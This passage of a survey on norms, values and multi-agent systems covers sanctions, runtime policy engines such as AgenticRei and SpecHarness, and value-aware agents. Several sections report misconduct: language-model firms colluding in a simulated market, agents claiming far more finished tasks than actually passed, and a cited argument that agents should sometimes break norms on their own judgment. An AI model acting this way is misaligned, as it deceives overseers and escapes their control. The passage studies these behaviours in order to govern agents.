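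Simulation is more useful for exposing bad definitions of values. The designer who defined fairness as evaders being poor can see that 30 honest agents are trapped in poverty with them, and correct the score before anyone applies the norms. To learn whether the norms are robust, she should also vary the agents' behaviour and check each result against a second measure of the value, one that wasn't used in the search for norms.

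### Revising norms when values change

Both methods choose norms for values that stay fixed. In practice, people join and leave a system, change their minds, or discover what they value only when they have to act. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this problem. A system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can act on their values while complying with the norms. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues expect a state near equilibrium to be enough, and note that some disobedience may be desirable.

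They distinguish six types of misalignment, with examples mostly from a pandemic:

| What clashes | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
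| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Compliance rates can't reveal most of these. The person who gets vaccinated despite her principles counts as fully compliant, as does someone who obeys only from fear of a penalty. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as repeated violations of the same norm, open challenges to it, falling trust, and people's feelings about how it is enforced. They also propose that people could test a norm by breaking it in small, low-risk ways and explaining why, which would give the organisation a reason to reconsider it.

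When misalignment persists, the organisation can revise its norms or the members can reconsider their values. Norm revision would begin by identifying which norms cause the misalignment and whether it is temporary. A program would then search for changes to those norms' conditions, penalties or priorities, and the people affected would deliberate over the candidates. Existing methods mostly revise norms because they are ineffective or people disobey them, without accounting for the values they serve.

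The agenda includes two *tipping points*. At the first, a shift in values triggers a revision of the norms, for instance because people no longer trust the organisation to protect something they care about. At the second, a norm has become so widely accepted that it permanently changes people's values. Nobody has yet formalised these thresholds, though the emergency clause shows what part of the calculation could look like. If privacy has w times the weight of safety, the exception is better than a total ban as long as w is less than 1/q. With false emergencies in 20 per cent of ordinary cases (q = 0.2), the provider should drop the exception once patients give privacy more than five times the weight of safety. This calculation shows when a revision becomes justified, but patients might stop accepting the exception much earlier or tolerate it long afterwards.

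Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but if the vault changed its rules every week, coaches and patients could not rely on them.

Choosing norms that serve values is difficult partly because the two lack a common representation. Designers write norms explicitly, as rules or formulas of deontic logic, but they usually have to infer values from people's behaviour. Ajmeri and colleagues find no framework that unites the two. Their conclusion is slightly too strong when the designer is willing to write the values down, since a transition system can then represent a norm as a limit on the possible steps and a value as a score for states. But that representation loses much of what the norm languages record. In the tax society, for example, a norm is a row of percentages that doesn't show who owes the tax to whom or who may waive it. The representation also doesn't help with values that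 a program has learned from behaviour, because these may have no definition that anyone can compare with a rule.

A less technical difficulty with the proposal is that a system can bring its norms and people's values into equilibrium by changing either one, and both approaches score the same on a measure of alignment. A vault provider that wants to sell readings could stop selling them or persuade patients to care less about privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues want value reflection to respect autonomy and keep people involved. A specification that enforced this would need norms about how an organisation may influence its members' values, and the organisation couldn't have sole power to revise those norms.

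## Whether violations should be made impossible

Once the vault provider has chosen its norms, it has to decide whether to have its software block a coach who tries to forward readings, or to let her forward them and hold her to account afterwards. Many systems do some of both. Custard, for example, leaves most norms open to violation but assumes that access-control software prevents anyone from violating an authorisation.

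### The case for blocking

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as making some paths in a transition system inaccessible. If no path leads from "the coach holds the readings" to "an advertiser holds them", the designer can guarantee that no run includes this transfer, without needing to know which coaches will comply.

Blocking also works before the harm occurs. A fine may discourage the next leak, but it can't make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. Blocking doesn't rely on the judgement of the coach or her agent either, which helps especially if the agent is a language model that may apply the same clause differently on different runs.

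Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, reduces agents' autonomy. *Governing Governance* adds that regimentation works only if somebody can build the hard constraint, and leaves no room for exceptional cases, such as a driver who has to speed in an emergency.

A designer could build the existing emergency exception into the software, but the software would then have to find out whether there is an emergency. If the coach can declare one by pressing a button, violations are possible again, because she can press it when there is no emergency. If a second person has to confirm the emergency, the patient has to wait for the confirmation.

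### Why some violations will happen anyway

The review of eFLINT by its designers, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, argues that no system can prevent every violation by design. It gives four reasons, which all apply to the vault:

- **People interpret a norm differently.** The patient may think that a weekly average of her blood pressure is her data, and the coach may not.
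- **Norms conflict.** A court may order the coach to hand over readings that she must not forward. If the vault blocks the transfer, it forces her to disobey the court.
- **The details of a case affect what a norm means.** Whether giving the readings to a holiday stand-in counts as forwarding may depend on who employs the stand-in.
- **Some duties require people to act.** Notifying the patient is one of these, and a designer may choose not to automate others so that users keep their freedom of choice.

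These are good reasons to build in ways of detecting and responding to violations, as van Binsbergen and colleagues recommend, but weaker reasons for allowing any particular violation. Nobody disputes that selling readings to an advertiser is forwarding, so the vault can block that and leave people to decide about the weekly average.

### When an agent ought to break a norm

Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, go further and argue that a responsible agent should sometimes violate a norm. They rely on court cases because lawyers argue them for days or weeks and clear-cut disputes rarely reach court.

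In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a man told his therapist that he intended to kill a classmate, and killed her two months later. The therapist had warned campus police, but not the woman or her parents. The Supreme Court of California held that the parents had a claim against the therapist for failure to warn. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), where nobody was in imminent danger, the US Supreme Court upheld a therapist's right to keep session notes secret. Software that applied the same rule to both cases, whether to block disclosure or to allow it, would have been wrong in one of them.

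Singh and Singh accept the interests or values of the person the agent represents, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself as reasons for deviating from a norm. They test each deviation by the objective, subjective and practical standards that Singh had applied to consent. Suppose a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision. The tests are whether a collision was really imminent, whether the car's software had concluded that it was, and whether avoiding a minor collision was worth the risk of several head-on ones. An agent has no duty to deviate if it couldn't have foreseen the harm from complying.

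A program that checks only actions can't apply these tests, because the same action may be justified for one reason and not for another. Singh and Singh describe a volunteer who overstates a poor borrower's income on a loan application. If she does it to help him buy an expensive house, she may leave him with payments he can't afford. They think the deviation may meet all three standards if she does it to offset the bank's bias against minorities.

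They conclude that justified deviation is better evidence of trustworthiness than blind compliance. This is convincing for psychiatrists, but the cases were about people and judges decided them after the event, so they don't show that a software agent could have recognised the danger to Tarasoff in time. Singh and Singh suggest that agents ask a human about difficult cases, which is sensible when there is time to wait for an answer.

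### Attaching a sanction to a norm

If the software lets a violation happen, the specification has to state what follows. Singh and Singh hold that the legitimacy of a deviation should determine the sanction, so a sanction needs conditions of its own. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, provide for this in a language called NPL(s), which separates sanction rules from norms. The duty to notify could look like this:

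```
norm tell: forwarded(T) & not emergency
  -> obligation(coach, true, notified(T), '24 hours')
  if unfulfilled: late .

sanction-rule late: not unconscious(patient)
  -> sanction(coach, fine(400)) .

norm collect: sanction(coach, fine(X))
  -> obligation(vault, true, collected(X), '7 days')
  if unfulfilled: ignored .

sanction-rule ignored -> sanction(vault, report_to_regulator) .
```

An obligation specifies who owes it, a condition that must hold for it to stay in force (here `true`), what the party must achieve, and the deadline. If the coach sends no notice within 24 hours, the rule `late` fines her unless the patient is unconscious. A coach whose patient is unconscious has still violated the norm but pays nothing, whereas in an emergency she owes no notice at all. The last two rules put pressure on the vault provider to collect the fine. "Unfulfilled" is a final state in NPL(s),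 so the drafter must add another norm if the coach should still tell the patient after the deadline.

Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, also separate the *repair* of a violation from its punishment, using a temporal logic. In their example, a norm forbids littering in a plaza. Each violation activates a second norm, under which the person must repair the violation by picking up the litter before leaving, or pay a fine. Bystanders who see the littering must call the person out, and others must call out a bystander who doesn't. A norm of this kind can also apply to violations of itself, so it doesn't need an endless series of further norms to enforce it.

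Their logic labels each violation with its time, so it can count repeated breaches of one norm. But it can't represent two pending duties with different deadlines under the same norm. In this logic, a tenant owes June's rent only after she has paid May's or missed its deadline. A coach who forwards data twice in a day would not owe both notices at once, unless the drafter wrote a separate norm for each transfer.

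### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an advertiser offers the coach €100 for a patient's readings, and the fine for selling them is €400. If she cares only about money and keeps the €100 even when caught, her decision depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Expected result of selling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €40 | €60 gain |
| 25% | €100 | No gain or loss |
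| 40% | €160 | €60 loss |

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, state the general condition. Violation doesn't pay if

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability of enforcement, S the loss from the sanction, and Δπ the gain from violating the norm. Anagnou and Salge note that research on normative multi-agent systems treats sanctions in this way, as changes to agents' payoffs.

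Under this condition, fines have two weaknesses. A fixed fine fails to deter once the gain is large enough. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, deterring a coach from taking a €1,000 offer requires a fine of €4,000. Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because an honest coach who might be fined anyway has less to lose by selling. If 10 per cent of honest coaches are wrongly fined €400, the chance of catching a dishonest one has to rise from 25 to 35 per cent to deter selling equally well. In simulations where language-model agents report one another, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found enforcement more robust when it tracked each agent's reliability and escalated penalties for repeated misbehaviour.

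Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model with instructions to maximise profit, repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by each specialising in one good. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
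| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% |

Every norm in the third arrangement had an "or else" clause specifying the penalty. Fines rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and suspension, which the system used only 12 times, forced a firm's production to zero. The result is strong evidence that these models respond more to penalties than to a bare prohibition. It is weaker evidence that collusion itself fell so far, because the system based penalties on the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion. The firms also received regular notices about their status and how to improve it, so the fines may not account for the whole effect.

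### Rules that a language model does not apply

Blocking a language model's actions requires a program outside the model to decide which ones go ahead. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a program, AgenticRei, based on an older policy language called Rei. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A policy engine then permits or prohibits the action. If no rule applies or something fails, the engine denies the action.

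Rei has four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation. A permission can carry an obligation. For example, an agent is allowed to install software on a company's machine but must then notify the head of information security. In the health vault, permission to forward readings in an emergency could carry an obligation to notify the patient, with a dispensation while she is unconscious.

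This fits the reading on which the patient must be notified of every transfer. If the notice is instead a remedy for a breach, the duty to give it would arise only for transfers made outside the software, because AgenticRei blocks the forbidden transfer.

Rei also lets a drafter rank individual rules. In one example, a company bans the export of regulated data, but a higher-ranking permission lets an agent with a credential from a named compliance authority export it. Rules can cover whole categories, so a ban on reading protected health information applies to genetic test results once somebody has classified them as such.

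Joshi and colleagues compare Rei with the policy languages that companies already use:

| Language | Duties | Conflicts between rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rego | No construct; the drafter has to check for an earlier event by hand | Settled by the order in which policies load |
| Cedar | No construct | A ban always prevails |
| XACML | Instructions to the enforcing software, with no tracking | Settled by a method chosen for each set of policies |
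| Rei | Attached to permissions, with deadlines | Settled by explicit priorities |

The advantage is clear for duties but smaller for conflicts, because a drafter can often get the same verdict by writing the exception into the ban. An explicit priority is still easier for an auditor to find and question.

Speed is no obstacle, since each decision took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine, and the query itself took less than one. The prototype handles all four kinds of rule and their priorities. It only simulates credential checks, comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, and its integration with production agent systems is unfinished. Agents can still violate their duties, because AgenticRei can only register each duty and raise an alarm if the deadline passes.

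The paper relies on sample policies and doesn't test them on running agents. One sample shows a risk of blocking. It is meant to stop a payments agent from making large payments without treasury approval. But it permits only approved payments, and the engine denies whatever no rule permits, so on its own the policy would also block small payments. An auditor who applied the same faulty rule afterwards could notice the mistake and ignore the supposed violations, but software that applies it in advance stops the payments.

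### Mandatory and advisory requirements

In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) limit this risk with SpecHarness, a system that blocks an agent only over requirements that can be checked reliably. It uses a language model to turn the agent's instructions, guidelines and tool descriptions into a list of obligations. An obligation is *mandatory* only if it has a clear source in the text, trustworthy evidence can show whether it was met, and its checking program has passed a set of tests. Ambiguous or subjective requirements are *advisory*, so they guide the agent but can't stop it.

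The agent can't itself declare a mandatory obligation fulfilled. For example, if a guideline requires it to cancel a customer's booking and confirm the cancellation, a separate program checks for both before accepting the task as complete. Without such checks, seven recent models met 79.6 to 86.4 per cent of the requirements in a set of 87 tasks. The share of tasks each model claimed to have finished was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests.

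SpecHarness improved the results of all seven models on two benchmarks. The averages were:

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (87 tasks with tools and files): tasks passed | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| SkillsBench: requirements not met | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| GuideBench (1,042 decisions under guidelines): tasks passed | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| GuideBench: requirements not met | 10.4% | 5.0% |

The agents used 1.53 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 1.24 times as long on SkillsBench. Blocking alone doesn't explain the gains, because SpecHarness also gives agents feedback on their errors and lets them retry. SpecHarness could enforce only 44 per cent of the mandatory obligations on SkillsBench, and none on GuideBench, before the agent acted. It checked the others afterwards.

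The most useful result for the dispute about regimentation is that letting untested checks block the agent too lowered the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SkillsBench from 85.1 to 79.3 per cent. This stricter variant accepted faulty work slightly less often, but it made the model fail more tasks that it could complete unaided. However, these benchmarks mostly concern the quality of an agent's work rather than what it owes to an outsider such as the patient.

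### Which norms to block

Blocking suits a ban when its terms are clear, the banned act passes through the system's own software, and the harm cannot be undone. The vault should block transfers to advertisers for all these reasons, and because an advertiser might offer more than the fine.

Sanctions are better than prevention for duties to act, for norms whose terms people dispute, and for acts outside the software, as long as somebody can detect most violations. The duty to notify is an example, though software can still support it, for instance by withholding further readings from a coach who owes a notice.

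For the emergency clause, a block that the coach can override is probably best. She would give a reason, the vault would release the readings at once, and an auditor would later check whether there was an emergency, whether she believed there was, and whether forwarding the readings was a sensible response. Because every override leaves a record, a false claim is likely to be detected, and a moderate fine may be enough to deter it.

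A requirement to treat the patient considerately should stay advisory, since no program can check it reliably enough to justify stopping the coach's work.

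## How an agent weighs norms against people's values

The vault's software can leave the coach's agent a choice, such as whether to notify the patient on the family's shared phone or by private message. Researchers have built agents that make such choices by scoring each action for everyone it affects and picking the best one. These agents do well in simulations, but the researchers supplied most of the scores themselves, which is easier than finding out what real people value.

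### What the agent has to represent

According to Murukannaiah and colleagues, an agent has to represent the norms it is party to, its current situation, its available actions, and the goals and value preferences of its user and of the other people it affects. It also needs an *ethical posture*, a rule for responding to those other people's preferences. A system's norms can also embody a posture, which a user may not share. For instance, a hospital might write its norms to keep differences between patients small but admit a coach whose agent maximises total benefit.

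Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2023), in *Ethics in Multiagent Systems*, show why the posture matters with an example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Jess and Dan rate a pancake restaurant 10 and Alex rates it 2, while all three rate a pasta restaurant 7. An agent with a *utilitarian* posture maximises the total rating, so it chooses pancakes, by 22 to 21. An agent with an *egalitarian* posture minimises the differences between people's ratings, so it chooses pasta. By that measure, a restaurant that everybody rated 2 would be just as good. Because any single principle can give unintuitive results, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combine several in one agent, though they note that the principles may then conflict.

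### Whether to let a phone ring

A common example in this research is an app that decides whether a phone should ring or stay silent. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives payoffs for the phone's owner, the caller and the people nearby. The table applies them to two casual calls, with one other person in the room.

| | Owner (being reachable, working undisturbed) | Caller (getting through) | Neighbour (privacy) | Total | Lowest | Gap |
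|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party, stranger calls: answer | 0 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| Party, stranger calls: ignore | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.5 | 1.17 |
| Meeting, colleague calls: answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Meeting, colleague calls: ignore | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The norms conflict in both cases. People at a party are expected to answer calls, but also to ignore casual calls from strangers. People in a meeting are expected to ignore calls, but also to answer their colleagues.

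A utilitarian agent ignores both calls. An egalitarian agent answers the stranger's call at the party, because answering narrows the gap between payoffs and raises the lowest one. In the meeting, the gap is the same either way, so an agent that minimises the gap has no preference, while one that maximises the lowest payoff ignores the call. Both rules are called "egalitarian", so a specification has to state which one it uses.

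*Inequity aversion* starts from the user's own interests and subtracts a penalty for doing better than other people. Murukannaiah and colleagues compare this penalty to guilt. They don't give a formula, but a simple version is

own payoff − g × (total amount by which the user is ahead of the others),

where g is the strength of the guilt. If the owner answers in the meeting, she is 1.5 ahead of her neighbour, so the result is 0.5 − 1.5g. If she ignores the call, she is 0.5 ahead of the caller, so the result is −0.5g. Her agent therefore answers if g is below 0.5. At the party, it ignores the stranger unless g is above about 0.6. With weak guilt (g = 0.4), it answers in the meeting, where a utilitarian agent would not.

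Murukannaiah and colleagues also want the guilt to depend on whether the agent follows a norm. If the meeting's rule doubles the guilt for answering, then with g = 0.4, answering now scores 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and ignoring scores −0.2, so the agent keeps the phone silent. A large enough benefit to the owner could still outweigh the rule.

### Explaining a deviation

Adding up payoffs can lead to a bad decision when a family member urgently calls someone in a meeting. Answering gives the phone's owner and the caller a payoff of 1 each, and gives each neighbour (anyone else in the room) −1. Ignoring the call gives the owner −0.5, the caller −1 and each neighbour 1. A utilitarian agent that counts every neighbour answers if there is one, but ignores the urgent call if there are two.

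The neighbours would probably mind less if they knew why the phone rang. Ajmeri and colleagues built Poros, a system in which an agent that deviates from a norm reveals who called and how urgent the call was. The neighbours' agents then work out what they would have done and respond accordingly. The simulations had 250 or 1,000 agents that moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room for 3,000 steps. Other agents followed fixed norms or learned only from how people reacted to them.

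| | Average payoff | Share who saw actions as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norms | 0.53–0.56 | 52–53% |
| Learning from reactions | 1.11–1.22 | 61–64% |
| Revealing the context | 2.14–2.19 | 82–83% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the simulation assigns payoffs. When an agent reveals the context, a neighbour in a meeting who agrees that the call was worth answering gets a payoff of 1 instead of the −1 in the ordinary table. This change is plausible, but it is an assumption that the simulation doesn't test on people. Poros agents also reveal the context every time, so everyone in the meeting may learn that the owner's father is ill.

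*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) addresses the privacy problem with a system called Exanna. In the paper's example, Bella doesn't wear a mask at the office because the infection risk there is low and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella's agent mentions only the low risk. Exanna agents omit private facts unrelated to their user's values or the other person's. The agent receiving the explanation adds the stated facts to its own beliefs and accepts the explanation if it would then have acted the same way.

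Exanna was tested in a simulated pandemic with 200 agents, half of whom valued only health and half only freedom. Each of the ten runs lasted 30,000 steps.

| | Share everything | Share decision rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private facts withheld | 0% | About 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goals (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

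Tzeng and colleagues describe the effects on acceptance and payoff as large, but their measure divides each difference by the variation between runs, which was tiny. The gain in acceptance was small, at two more explanations in a hundred. The last row suggests a drawback, because Exanna agents whose explanations were rejected learned to give way more often. For example, Bella may keep her eczema private and end up wearing the mask.

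Exanna agents also know each other's values and believe whatever facts they receive, so an agent could invent an emergency without being caught. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest studying white lies, such as a father saying that his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation.

### Sharing a location with Elessar

An explanation helps after an agent has acted, but the agent may still have to choose between people who want different things. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tests a method for making this choice in a location-sharing app. In one example, Frank, a student, has promised to keep his mother Grace informed of where he is, and he enjoys the attention he gets from sharing his location publicly. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly.

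For each person and value, Elessar calculates the loss from an action as

weight × (best score − actual score) / (best score − worst score),

where the best and worst are taken over the available actions. S is the sum of all the losses and R is the largest single loss. The method rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and averages them to get Q, and the lowest Q wins. Harold gives his privacy a weight of 4, while none of Frank's values has a weight above 2.

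| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Minimising the total loss would mean sharing with everyone. Elessar shares only with Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's ban.

This result is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the principle that Ajmeri and colleagues cite, John Rawls's *maximin* rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. If the location is shared only with Grace, Frank loses 5 in total, more than Harold loses under any option. The method treats this as a small loss because it is spread over Frank's pleasure, recognition and security, none of which loses more than 2. Elessar therefore limits the largest loss to any single value rather than the largest total loss to any person.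 To apply Rawls's rule, it would have to add up each person's losses before comparing them.

To get realistic preferences, the researchers surveyed 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men. The students chose whom to share their location with in eight situations, from a graduation to a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre, and with different companions. In a second round, they also saw which values each choice would promote or harm. The researchers then simulated 580 agents with the students' preferences and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies:

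| Strategy | Average payoff | Lowest payoff in an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 |
| Follow the user's preferences | 1.226 | −1.138 |
| Follow the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 |
| Share as little as anyone wants | 1.065 | −1.554 |

Elessar's average was only about 2 per cent higher than the majority strategy's, but its worst results were half as bad. In a society of people who worry little about privacy, the majority strategy had a slightly higher average. The most private strategy did worst on both measures, probably because sharing can matter for safety. One respondent, for instance, wanted to share their location with everyone during a hurricane.

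The students supplied the choices, but the researchers set the payoffs, including how quickly satisfaction falls when the app departs from someone's preferred choice. Nobody used the app, so the study can't show whether people would find its decisions fair.

### Asking people what they value

Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires. In the Rokeach Value Survey, people rank 18 goals, such as freedom, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty. In the Schwartz Value Survey, they rate the importance of 57 items. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they rate how much they resemble each of 40 briefly described people.

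The answers describe priorities in life as a whole, so a patient who ranks security above independence hasn't said whether her coach may ring her daughter. But the evidence Murukannaiah and colleagues cite against surveys comes from hypothetical dilemmas like the trolley problem, and people may know much better how they want their phone to behave. The Elessar survey relied on an earlier finding that a few decisions are enough to predict someone's privacy preferences accurately.

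Axies, a method outlined in 2023 slides by Ajmeri and colleagues, produces a list of values for one setting. Annotators read users' opinions with the help of language-processing software. Each annotator first notes values alone, and the group then merges the lists and gives every value a name, keywords and a defining goal. For a health vault, the list might include "not alarming my family", which is hard to find in a general questionnaire. The list doesn't show how much each patient cares about each value.

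Murukannaiah and colleagues propose that the agent learn those weights from what its user does, whether she approves of the agent's actions, and how other people react. The agent would also have to work out her reasons. A user who silences her phone in a library may be considerate, or she may want to concentrate. Only the considerate user would let it ring when the library is empty, so an agent that learned her choice without the reason could choose wrongly there. They report no test of the proposal.

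### Learning values from choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that first learns what each value means in a given setting, then how much weight a particular person gives it.

For the meaning, the program sees pairs of action sequences and how strongly one is preferred to the other with respect to a single value. It fits a scoring function R under which the strength of preference for sequence a over sequence b is

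e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b)).

Equal scores give 0.5, and the result approaches 1 as a's lead grows. It finds the weights using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for weights that would explain a person's observed behaviour as an attempt to get the highest score.

One test simulated firefighters who balance professionalism, meaning sound and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible whatever the consequences. The program recovered the weights they gave these two values almost exactly. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800.

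The other test simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver gave these values weights of 0, 33 and 67 per cent, but the program estimated 14.8, 40.5 and 44.7 per cent. The estimated weights still reproduced the driver's routes. Fast roads also tended to use less fuel, so caring about sustainability led to much the same choices as caring about time. The estimated weights gave the right preference for 95 per cent of random pairs of routes, including poor routes that the driver would never take.

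The method would be harder to apply to real people. The simulated agents behaved exactly as it assumes, and the program estimated the weights from their full decision rules rather than from a sample of their choices. Learning what each value meant also took 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons, far more than most users would provide.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses answers from 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose between two train journeys nine times. The program had to explain their choices by time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of each person's choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5 per cent:

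| Group | Approximate size | Main weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 92% |
| Time | 88 | Time 70%, comfort 26% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 89% |

The program had no information about why people were travelling, but the groups make sense. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were almost twice as common in the cost group.

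The large comfort group is less convincing. The researchers defined one journey as more comfortable than another if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where these two criteria disagreed, the program could assign any comfort score. They suspect that it used this freedom to explain choices that had little to do with comfort. A model that wasn't constrained by the meanings of the values matched 96.4 per cent of choices, so an explanation in terms of three understandable values is considerably less accurate.

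### Can behaviour reveal values at all?

The Shanghai driver illustrates a general problem with inverse reinforcement learning: many sets of values fit the same behaviour. The differences may not matter on familiar routes if the program predicts the right choices, but people want an agent to handle new situations too. If a new road saves time but uses more fuel, an agent using the estimated weights would count the fuel against the road, even though the driver doesn't care about fuel.

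The agent would do better to ask about cases where the candidate explanations disagree. It could show the driver two routes, one faster and one greener, and learn more from her answer than from watching her commute for another month. The 2026 paper has a related theorem about learning what a value means. If the score is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen sequences can be enough to determine it, so four routes can be enough for the road network's three features. But the theorem requires people to state exactly how strongly they prefer one route to another.

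A more serious objection is that people don't always act on their values. Someone may take a slow train because she likes it or because she never looked up the fast one. A patient who accepts every consent form may not care about privacy, or may care a great deal and have given up reading the forms. The learning methods mostly assume that people choose mainly according to their values. Asking people for their reasons would help to separate these cases, although their explanations can be as unreliable as their survey answers.

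A person's behaviour is good evidence for setting low-stakes defaults, such as when a phone should vibrate. But nobody can undo a disclosure of medical data, so the agent should treat an inferred preference about it as a guess and ask the patient to confirm it.

### Overriding the user

An agent that considers other people will sometimes act against its user's wishes. In the Poros simulations, this went wrong when "considerate" agents gave neighbours' payoffs more weight than their users'. Their average payoff was −0.14, compared with 2.14 for agents in the same network that weighted everybody equally. The considerate agents ignored calls that they should have answered, which also hurt the callers. "Selfish" agents scored 2.13, almost as much as those with equal weights.

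Selfish agents did well because answering a call usually benefits both the owner and the caller, and only the neighbours object. This result doesn't generalise to cases like Frank and Harold's, where users want opposite things. In the Elessar simulations, agents that followed only their own users' preferences had lower average and worst-case payoffs.

Other people can also exploit a considerate agent. If Harold had given his privacy a weight below 2, Elessar would have shared the location with everyone, so Harold has a reason to exaggerate that weight. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that acting ethically unavoidably leads to some exploitation, and suggest sanctions and guilt as possible remedies.

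Murukannaiah and colleagues reduce the conflict with the user by including the posture in the agent's model of the user, so a user who wants a less accommodating agent can have one. However, this does not protect Harold if Frank prefers a selfish agent. Elessar does not enforce norms, and Harold's ban affects the decision only through the scores, so a large enough benefit to Frank could outweigh it.

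For the health vault, keeping the patient's claims out of the weighing would be safer. The coach's agent would first discard any action that violates the ban on forwarding or misses the deadline for a notice, unless an exception applies. It would then use the patient's values to choose among the remaining actions, such as ringing the shared phone or sending a private message. The coach could still adjust how her agent treats other people, but she couldn't use that setting to cancel a duty she owes the patient.

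## Whether ordinary text can be turned into a faithful specification

An agent that discards every rule-breaking action depends on whoever wrote its rules. That person usually started from a contract, policy or statute in ordinary prose. Language models can now do much of the translation into formal rules accurately if the prose is already precise. Deciding what unclear prose means still takes judgement, and even people with legal training interpret it differently.

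Mistakes in turning law into code can be expensive. Australia's "robodebt" system matched data automatically to find welfare overpayments. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) recount in *Encoding legislation* how legal errors in its code led to hundreds of thousands of false debts and a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

### Three steps from text to verdict

FLINT, the method from which eFLINT grew, separates three steps. *Interpretation* means turning the text into structured norms, *qualification* means deciding which terms of those norms fit the facts of a case, and *assessment* means working out whether the parties complied.

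To interpret a sentence, an analyst looks for the acts, duties, actors and facts in it, and copies the words into a frame with fixed fields. For the second clause of the running example, the frame might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Act | forward the data |
| Actor | third party |
| Object | the data |
| Interested party | patient |
| Creates | duty to notify the patient within a day |

Because the analyst copies the source's words, a reader can trace each rule back to them. But the frame doesn't show whether the notice is a remedy for a breach or a duty after every transfer, and both readings are defensible. The clause mentions no breach, which suggests a duty after every transfer, but it comes straight after a ban and begins "If the third party *does* forward the data", which suggests a remedy.

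Qualification also needs judgement, for example when two nurses disagree about whether there is an emergency. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* treats interpretation and qualification as subjective steps that people may dispute in court. Only assessment becomes unambiguous once someone has formalised both the norms and the facts.

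An analyst can make a judgement when writing the specification or leave it to whoever applies the specification to a case. If she defines an emergency as a call to the ambulance service, it is easy to decide which cases qualify, but the definition excludes a patient driven to hospital by a neighbour. If she leaves the word undefined, somebody has to interpret it in every case.

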